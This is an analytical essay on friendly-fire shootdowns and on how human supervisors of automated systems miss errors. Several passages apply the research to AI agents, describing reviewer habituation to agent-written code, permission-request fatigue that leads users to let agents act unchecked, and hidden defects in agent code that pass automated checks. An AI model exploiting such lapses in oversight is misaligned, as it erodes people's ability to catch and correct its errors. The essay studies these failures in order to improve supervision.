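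There is a good argument for the Navy's emphasis on people. If many ships had the same IFF fault and only one is known to have shot down an American jet, the fault was not enough by itself to cause an accident. Something about the Gettysburg must have contributed, and its lack of practice with the strike group is an obvious candidate. A crew that has seldom watched an air wing return may not know what a normal return looks like on its screens. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. A shortage of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea, had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the whole group to two days. According to Marine Corps Times, one official in the group told investigators that two days left no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

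However, an accident that requires several things to go wrong will be rare even if one of them is present on every ship, so the other ships' record does not show that they were safe. At least one similar error had also occurred in the Red Sea. According to Business Insider, a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, but the missiles never reached it because of a technical fault in the ship's radar.

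Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the Gettysburg's main system for working with other units, which affected identification, tracking and weapons coordination. Yet the people on watch in December did not know that their IFF had failed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in the region, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they saw. Even with faulty equipment, the crew might have held fire if they had known that a contact that didn't answer IFF could be friendly.

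### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its sensors detected, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the recordings.

Iran Air Flight 655 had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to the recorded data, the airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian IFF code, but the ship's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. When Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, the data showed the aircraft at about 12,000 feet and still climbing, while crew members were reporting that it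 was much lower and descending.

The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 partly because an operator briefly saw a military IFF code that they associated with Iranian fighters. The tapes contained no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty's report suggested that the operator had left the query aimed at the airfield after the Airbus had moved away, so a military aircraft there could have answered. If so, the equipment detected a real reply and a person assigned it to the wrong aircraft.

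Later information should have corrected this. The report proposed that operators had instead unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". This explanation came after the fact, and investigators could not observe the operators' thoughts. The mismatch between the operators' reports and the tapes is much firmer evidence.

The equipment gave largely correct information, but its design made the error easier to make. The large displays the captain used did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays when he endorsed the report. Because the crew never had a clear warning from Aegis, the accident is poor evidence that they would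 have ignored one.

The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time he was also directing the battle with the gunboats, and his ship sent repeated radio warnings but got no reply. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, assessed the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat. His ship was not in the gun battle, but a correct human judgement was possible in the time and with the evidence available in the area.

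This accident exposes a gap in the simple formula for two judges, which counts only wrong shots that begin with a wrong label. A person can also fire on an aircraft that the machine has described correctly:

P(wrong shot) = P(wrong label) × P(person fires, given a wrong label) + P(correct label) × P(person fires, given a correct label)

The earlier invented example gave one wrong shot for every 1,000 friendly aircraft. If operators also fired on one in 1,000 of the correctly labelled friendly aircraft, the total would nearly double, to about two in 1,000. Even such a rare error would matter because nearly all friendly aircraft would be correctly labelled. A human supervisor prevents some of the machine's errors but adds new ones, so supervision helps only if it prevents more errors than it adds.

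The two naval investigations also judged the captains differently. Fogarty gave weight to what Rogers's crew had told him and to the little time he had, and recommended no disciplinary action. The Gettysburg investigators measured the decision against the "totality of information available" to the captain. Fogarty's standard is fairer to someone who receives false reports under pressure, but the later standard is more useful for judging the safety of the whole design, because a correct altitude reading doesn't protect passengers if it never reaches the person deciding whether to fire.

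### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation. Tehran's airspace remained open to airliners.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the error to the crew's failure to realign the missile system with north after moving it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. The radar detected a real aircraft, but the operator's display showed it in the wrong direction, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's international airport seemed to be approaching the capital from the south-west.

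According to the Iranian report, the operator tried to pass details of the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required him to hold fire if he could not get approval. He concluded that the target was a threat and launched one missile, then another. The first exploded near the airliner less than three minutes after take-off.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Iranian general who commanded the force responsible, said soon afterwards that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh had an interest in stressing how little time there was, but if the figure is even roughly right, the operator had no realistic chance to discover a misalignment while the target approached. Studying the screen more carefully would not have helped, because the same error affected every bearing on it.

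The operator needed evidence from outside the unit, and a call to someone who knew about the departure could have supplied it. The Iranian procedure required a second person's approval for this reason, and it sensibly prohibited firing if a broken connection kept the unit from hearing from the centre. But the equipment let the operator launch without that approval.

Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, appointed its own forensic team. In its 2021 report, the team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated and thought the operator had probably acted on his own mistaken belief. It placed much of the responsibility on senior Iranian officials, who had let civilian aircraft fly near missile units on alert and had failed to control those units properly. It also criticised Iran for giving too little evidence for its explanation.

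That criticism limits how far the misalignment can be relied on as an explanation. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and outsiders could not examine the missile unit. The 107-degree error is a precise and plausible explanation, but it rests mainly on Iranian evidence. If it is correct, all three assumptions behind supervision failed together: the operator could not see the error, had very little time and had no independent source of information. Even so, obeying the rule to wait would have saved the aircraft.

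### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the U.S. military command for the region, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. That phrase could mean a ground battery or a fighter.

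Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that, by 3 March, people familiar with the episode were saying ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which a U.S. official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. In June, Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) still described that account as uncorroborated. CENTCOM had promised further information, but its investigation has not yet publicly settled the matter.

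If the official was right, this was mainly a failure of human identification. A fighter pilot also uses radar and IFF, but can fly closer and look. A former U.S. Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, identify it by sight. A missing reply would not justify an attack unless the aircraft showed hostile intent. The former pilot found the incident "perplexing" and thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

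The same pilot inferred from the crews' survival that someone had fired from behind, probably with a heat-seeking missile carrying a fairly small warhead. Such missiles usually have a short range, so the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to see the jets. These inferences are informed speculation by someone outside the investigation. No public source establishes what appeared on the Kuwaiti pilot's displays or what ground controllers had said.

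The pilot had some reason to expect Iranian aircraft. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and TWZ reports that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft that week. In June, three men presented as Iranian pilots said on state television that they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5s and that the resulting confusion had led to the shootdowns. They had a motive to claim credit, and their account does not explain why the Kuwaiti pilot would mistake F-15Es for the much smaller F-5s.

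A single mistake by the pilot could account for the loss of all three aircraft. If each identification had been an independent judgement with a one-in-ten chance of error, the chance of getting all three wrong would have been one in 1,000. But a pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile will probably apply that belief to every aircraft in it, so the chance is much closer to one in ten. The Gettysburg's second launch may have followed from its first in the same way. Requiring a person to approve every shot therefore provides less protection than the number of approvals suggests, unless something makes the person reconsider between shots.

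All four accidents happened during an attack or when people expected one, as did the loss of the American F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026. Slayton reports that CENTCOM said the F-16 was lost after several Iranian drone and missile threats, though it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Expecting enemies at such times is reasonable, because more of them are likely to be present. The timing alone cannot prove that fear caused the errors, since crews seldom have weapons ready to fire in quieter periods. But strikes and retaliation also put many friendly aircraft in the air, some returning with damaged equipment or by unplanned routes, so a crew that correctly believes an attack is under way can still misidentify the next aircraft on its screen.

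## Whether operators notice the automation's errors

The crews in these accidents were expecting an attack, but air-defence crews spend most of their time waiting for one. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the U.S. Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in 2004, asked how to get vigilance at the right moment from people whose job is nearly a full day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley later quoted his question in *Patriot Wars*.

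Vane had asked Hawley's group at the Army Research Laboratory to explain the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. According to Hawley, Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance", of operators who barely understood what their displays showed, and of an "absolute trust in automation". Psychologists study these as different problems. Operators' attention drifts when little happens. Alert operators may still check the automation less because it is usually right. Those who do check may let the automation's output influence how they interpret the evidence.

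The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such problems are hard to avoid. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator whatever the machine cannot handle, but routine work keeps operators' skills fresh and helps them sense the state of the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates her argument that the more the automation can do, the less prepared the operator is to step in when it matters most. Better software makes this worse in one respect, because a Patriot operator who has watched the system classify thousands of tracks correctly has had no practice at recognising a wrong classification.

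Mitchell and colleagues think the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They make this case in a position paper, and some of their evidence for lost skill comes from early studies and users' own accounts.

### Attention

Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on declining attention in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force was worried about radar operators missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps during the first half hour and more than one in four after that, although the later ones were no harder to see.

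Operators fail to monitor automation when they are busy as well as when they are bored. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. People lost situation awareness mainly by failing to monitor, most often because another task had distracted them. An earlier example is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972 after its crew, working on a suspect landing-gear light, did not notice that they were descending.

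People can also look directly at something without noticing it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had added a matchbook-sized image of a gorilla to the scans. Because the task had narrowed what the radiologists treated as relevant, 83% of them failed to report the gorilla, though many had looked straight at it.

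Shin found something similar in language models. Four models mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8% to 53% of cases when told to work up a nodule in detail, but nearly every time when told to report everything significant. Newer models may do better. But if designers give a machine and its supervisor the same narrow task, both may leave out the same danger, which makes the supervisor a weaker check than the simple formula for two judges assumes.

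### Checking less

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how constant reliability affects people's ability to catch automation's errors. Twenty-four volunteers flew a simple simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while automation watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults it occasionally missed. The group whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of these, while the group whose automation alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%.

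In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the faults the automation missed, so the faults were visible. The volunteers in the first experiment had shifted their attention to the tasks that needed it, and they had little reason to shift it back because the automation behaved the same way from one minute to the next.

Is that a mistake? Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because someone who divides their attention sensibly among several instruments will still miss things. By this reasoning, a check is worth making when

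error rate × chance that the check catches the error × harm prevented > cost of the check

Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and a check catches half of the wrong ones. The check is then worth making if a wrong shot is more than 2,000 times as bad as the delay. That threshold is easy to meet in a quiet sky, when a wrong shot would kill two people and the check takes a few seconds. It is much harder to meet during a missile salvo, because the delay may also lead to deaths.

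Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

Field data tend to be more ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have grown careless with the agents' code, or the code may have improved, since developers updated the agents during the study period. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality.

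Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The finding about experts matters most for missile defence, because critics usually reply to studies of students that professionals would do better.

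### Following the advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) that an aid can mislead people by failing to report an event as well as by giving wrong advice. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the gauges. The students knew that the gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Missing such an event is an error of omission. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students made an error of commission by following it about 65% of the time.

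Experienced people notice more of the automation's errors, but not enough to be relied on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then included wrong ones. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

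Some of the failure to notice errors may have little to do with automation. Shin cites a study in which physicians who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. On the Vincennes, sailors misled their captain by reporting that an aircraft was descending, though no machine had mislabeled it.

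Advice is not harmful on the whole, either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed unaided. The net effect of an aid therefore depends as much on how often its advice is correct as on its user.

The experiments closest to air defence use pictures of aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed 23% of their answers. After AI advice, people who knew least about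 AI changed an estimated 20% of their answers, those in the middle 25% and those who knew most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Participants had correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and guessing would have given 2.5. People who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The 23% also includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

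Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with the public's 52%. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When only trials where the AI was wrong are counted, the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. These estimates are closer to the term in the two-judge formula that determines how much supervision is worth.

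Operators do not always follow bad advice, then. Some evidence from ordinary work is also encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist consultations. Doctors' notes written with and without its help were almost impossible to tell apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments. The comparison did not test what they did when an assessment was wrong.

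### Alarms that people ignore

An operator can also trust the machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) follows the human-factors literature in calling over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and notes that false alarms often cause disuse. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to an unreliable alarm about as often as it is true, so if a quarter of the alarms are real, they respond to roughly a quarter of them.

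This can be a bad compromise. In the earlier example, nine real missiles and 41 misclassified friendly aircraft set off alarms, so 18% of the alarms were real. If the crew engaged a random 18% of these targets, it would fire on about seven friendly aircraft and let about seven missiles through. Scepticism helps only if the crew can tell which alarms are more likely to be false.

It is less clear how common this kind of distrust is among soldiers. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But they analysed 516 cadet trials, about as many easy rounds with AI advice as 236 cadets would complete, so the 45% seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output, but that crew seems to have misread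 the data rather than overruled it.

People can come to ignore software's permission requests, much as operators ignore alarms. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of people who use AI agents, only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests in a session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

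Unlike someone who disbelieves a missile warning and does nothing, someone who is tired of permission requests says yes to them. Too many requests can therefore turn an in-the-loop system into an automatic one without anybody changing its settings.

### Explanations and warnings

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained defects that passed the automatic checks, and participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

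The study also included code that visibly failed its checks, and participants readily noticed these failures. If the very next task contained a hidden defect, they resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. If one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11, though this group had only six people, so the true drop may be smaller. If the effect of a visible failure does fade after a single success, it would be of little use to a crew that sees thousands of correct labels between errors. The effect of feedback may last longer. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though participants also had more practice by then.

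Showing people more of the machine's reasoning has mostly helped less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display that shows users what an agent has done on the web. The 12 people in the final study found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Participants in the paper's studies who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

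Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether its advice was correct. People still followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement did not make them better at rejecting errors. Written explanations improved their decisions overall, but mainly because people followed an AI that was usually right. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case saw a similar apparent agreement between a hostile label and an unanswered IFF query.

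*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easy compared with working it out alone. Effort seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Explanations that point to evidence the user can quickly check are therefore more promising than those that only give the machine's reasons, but a missile crew may have no such evidence available.

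Operators sometimes catch errors that the automation misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These shares are low partly because the agents caught many errors themselves by reading code and logs. The person was more useful for noticing results that made no scientific sense, which requires the kind of outside knowledge that advocates of supervision have in mind.

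### From the laboratory to a missile crew

The rate at which people miss the automation's errors varies widely between experiments. In all the experiments below, the automation was wrong far more often than a working air-defence system would be.

| People and task | How often the automation was wrong | Errors that got past people |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers watching engine gauges, 1993 | It missed 12.5% or 44% of faults | About 67% with constant reliability, 18% with varying |
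| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | About 80% of readings wrong for the inexperienced, 55% for the very experienced |
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | About half the time | About 8% |
| Programmers checking an agent's code | Four tasks in six, two of them with hidden defects | 61% of hidden defects |

People would probably be worse at catching rarer errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. In the 2003 war, American Patriot batteries wrongly engaged about one friendly sortie in 20,000. Skitka's students also had gauges that were always right, and the cadets in the easier rounds could see the aircraft's shape for themselves, whereas a Patriot operator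 sees a symbol that the software has drawn.

Low stakes bias the results in the other direction. A student loses nothing by following bad advice, but a soldier who knows that a wrong shot can kill a colleague is likely to check more carefully. Higher stakes may also make holding fire seem more dangerous. Training could help too. The cadets' results are consistent with that, although the cadets differed from the public in skill and took the test three years later.

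Hawley's study of the Patriot shootdowns is the closest evidence on professional crews. In 2004 his team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found a culture that gave operators few reasons to doubt the machine. Training did not cover the classification errors seen in operational tests. The army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its inquiries criticised the training for "rote drills". One army board thought Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

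Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did largely what the army had taught them. Their training also makes the Patriot cases hard to compare with the experiments. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway, whereas many Patriot operators believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Telling crews about known faults might correct some of that false belief without making them less likely to follow an aid they know can be wrong. To find out how often informed crews would still accept errors, an army would have to hide a few wrong labels among weeks of correct ones and count how many the crews approved.

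## How reliable an aid must be to help its user

A crew that approves some wrong labels may still do better with the machine than without it, because the machine is usually right and an unaided crew would also make mistakes. Whether the aid helps depends partly on its reliability and partly on whether it and the crew mislabel the same tracks.

### Sensitivity and the alarm threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge raises an alarm. Suppose a classifier gives every track a score for how much it resembles a missile. Missiles score higher on average than friendly aircraft, but each group's scores spread out in a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The classifier's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard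 deviations. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, put chance performance at a d′ of 0 and nearly perfect performance at 5. Anyone with a record of the judge's answers can calculate it:

d′ = z(share of missiles reported) − z(share of friendly aircraft reported as missiles)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

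The threshold is the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. Moving it exchanges misses for false alarms without changing d′, as in this example of a classifier with a d′ of 1.5.

| Threshold | Missiles reported | Friendly aircraft reported as missiles |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44% | 5% |
| Neutral | 77% | 23% |
| Low | 95% | 56% |

A classifier with a d′ of 3 could also report 95% of missiles but would mislabel only 9% of friendly aircraft. In these terms, the RAF Board wanted a higher threshold for anti-radiation missiles, whereas a working IFF transponder on the Tornado would have raised d′.

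Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers tend to choose low alarm thresholds because they usually assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions, which are rare, well over half of the alarms may be false.

### What a second judge can add

Suppose that half of all tracks are missiles and half are friendly aircraft, and that an operator and a machine each have a d′ of 1.5 with a neutral threshold. Each is right about 77% of the time alone. If they share how strong the evidence looks to them, and someone averages the two scores, the difference between missiles and aircraft stays the same while some of the random error cancels out. How much cancels depends on the correlation between their errors, r:

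d′ of the pair = d′ of each × √(2 ÷ (1 + r))

| Correlation between their errors | d′ of the pair | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.12 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 1.68 | 80% |
| 1 (identical) | 1.50 | 77% |

When the two judges' errors are independent, the second judge removes more than a third of the mistakes. At a correlation of 0.6, most of that benefit disappears, and if the errors are identical, there is no benefit, however carefully the operator thinks. An operator who sees only the machine's display is close to the bottom row, while one with outside information is nearer the top.

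These figures assume that the pair share how certain they are. Patriot gives its crew a coloured symbol, which carries less information than a score. An operator who has independent evidence and gives such a label exactly the right weight would be right about 84% of the time. If the operator also reduces their own evidence to a yes or no, and the pair settle disagreements by tossing a coin, accuracy falls to 77%, because two equally good judges who only compare votes gain nothing on average.

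People also misjudge how independent a machine's advice is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its predictions as independent of their own judgments. A radiologist who assumes independence will be too reassured when the AI agrees, since the same feature of the image may have misled both.

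### The 70% figure

The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007). They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. Schuler, in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), counts 20 studies as the source of these comparisons, though other papers count 16 or 22. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if it did neither, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study compared several reliability levels. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

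In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) tested this figure for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They objected to scoring by statistical significance, which depends heavily on the number of participants, and used the size of each effect instead. They also dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison without the aid. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they put the crossover at 65%.

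This is weak confirmation, because the 95% confidence interval for the crossover ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from one research group that used similar simulated flights. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossover. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped, so the task and the kind of error matter a good deal too. The one study on combat identification, by Wang and colleagues, found gains with aids that were 75% and 88% reliable, though only the gain at 88% was statistically significant. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) cites a 2013 version of the analysis for a figure of 67%.

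*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, tested this more directly with 65 engineering students. The students flew a simulation in which they steered, managed fuel and watched four gauges for faults. One group had no alarm for the gauges, while the others had alarms that caught between 68.75% and 93.75% of the faults. Even students with the least reliable alarm caught more faults than the unaided group. But eye-tracking showed that they spent about as much time looking at the gauges as the unaided group, and their steering did not improve with practice, while the other groups' steering did. The alarms missed faults but never raised false alarms, so the experiment did not test how false alarms affect users.

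### Why people keep using a poor aid

Wickens and Colcombe note that people can keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Heavy workload explains much of this. The engine-gauge experiments showed that busy people check less to save attention for other tasks. Schuler found that people with an imperfect threat detector gave up some accuracy at detecting threats to spend more time on a steering task. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, the students with the worst alarm kept checking instead, which protected their accuracy, but they lost most of the relief that the alarm was supposed to bring.

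A heavy workload can also lead people to ignore alarms. Schuler describes four experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false and participants had no way to check them, many left a large share unanswered. Giving them access to the underlying data greatly reduced the number of ignored alarms, even when checking took more effort. When the experimenters made participants' other task harder, participants went back to ignoring alarms.

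### Why one figure cannot fit rare disasters

An aid's measured reliability depends on how many easy cases are counted. In the 2003 war, with nine missiles among about 41,000 friendly sorties, a device that never raised an alarm would have been 99.98% reliable and would have missed every missile. A device that correctly identified 70% of missiles and 70% of friendly sorties would have reported about 12,300 friendly sorties as missiles. Nobody would want either device, though the first is far above the supposed crossover of 70% and the second is at it.

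Rein and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the aviation agency's software. It passed their 65% mark when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, and failed when they gave no such credit. Many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. They also looked for a crossover in the share of alarms that are true, which would mean more to a controller, but the published experiments showed no dependable relationship between that share and performance.

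The cost of each kind of error matters as well. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to fire only when

(chance of this evidence from a missile ÷ chance of it from a friendly aircraft) > (friendly aircraft ÷ missiles) × (cost of a wrong shot ÷ cost of a missed missile)

If a missed missile kills 1,000 people and a wrong shot kills ten, figures loosely based on Bertuccelli's estimates, then in the conditions of 2003 a crew should fire only when the evidence favours a missile by at least about 46 to 1. In an attack with 900 missiles and as many friendly sorties as in 2003, the crew should fire even if the evidence favours a friendly aircraft by up to about two to one. The right threshold changes a hundredfold with the same equipment, and it would change again for anyone who valued the lives differently.

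An aid can improve average performance while making a terrible error more likely. The experiments behind the 70% figure could not show this, because they measured average performance over many small decisions, in which the penalty for missing a gauge reading was a few points.

### False alarms and misses change behaviour differently

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance is taking no action when it is silent, on the assumption that all is well. False alarms should weaken compliance, because people learn that alarms are often false. Misses should weaken reliance, because people learn that problems can occur without an alarm, and they go back to watching the raw data.

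Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with a simulated flight in which volunteers steered while watching for system failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and two other groups had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these two aids reported every failure but also raised an alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong. The other never raised a false alarm but reported only 20% of failures.

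Misses reduced reliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid also steered worse than people with no aid. Rein and colleagues list effect sizes for that aid that are more than two standard deviations below unaided performance, while those for the miss-prone aid are smaller and not statistically significant. Their crossover depends on only two studies, including this one, so part of the evidence for a reliability limit is specifically about aids that raise too many false alarms.

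Later results suggest that false alarms are not always the worse error. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, student pilots steered while a display warned them of approaching aircraft. The display was about 75% reliable in both experiments, but in one it made as many false alarms as misses, and in the other it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the display that made more false alarms, but they identified conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted that slower responses might help, because the paths of two aircraft become clearer as they converge. The RAF Board's view that waiting might have saved the Tornado follows the same logic.

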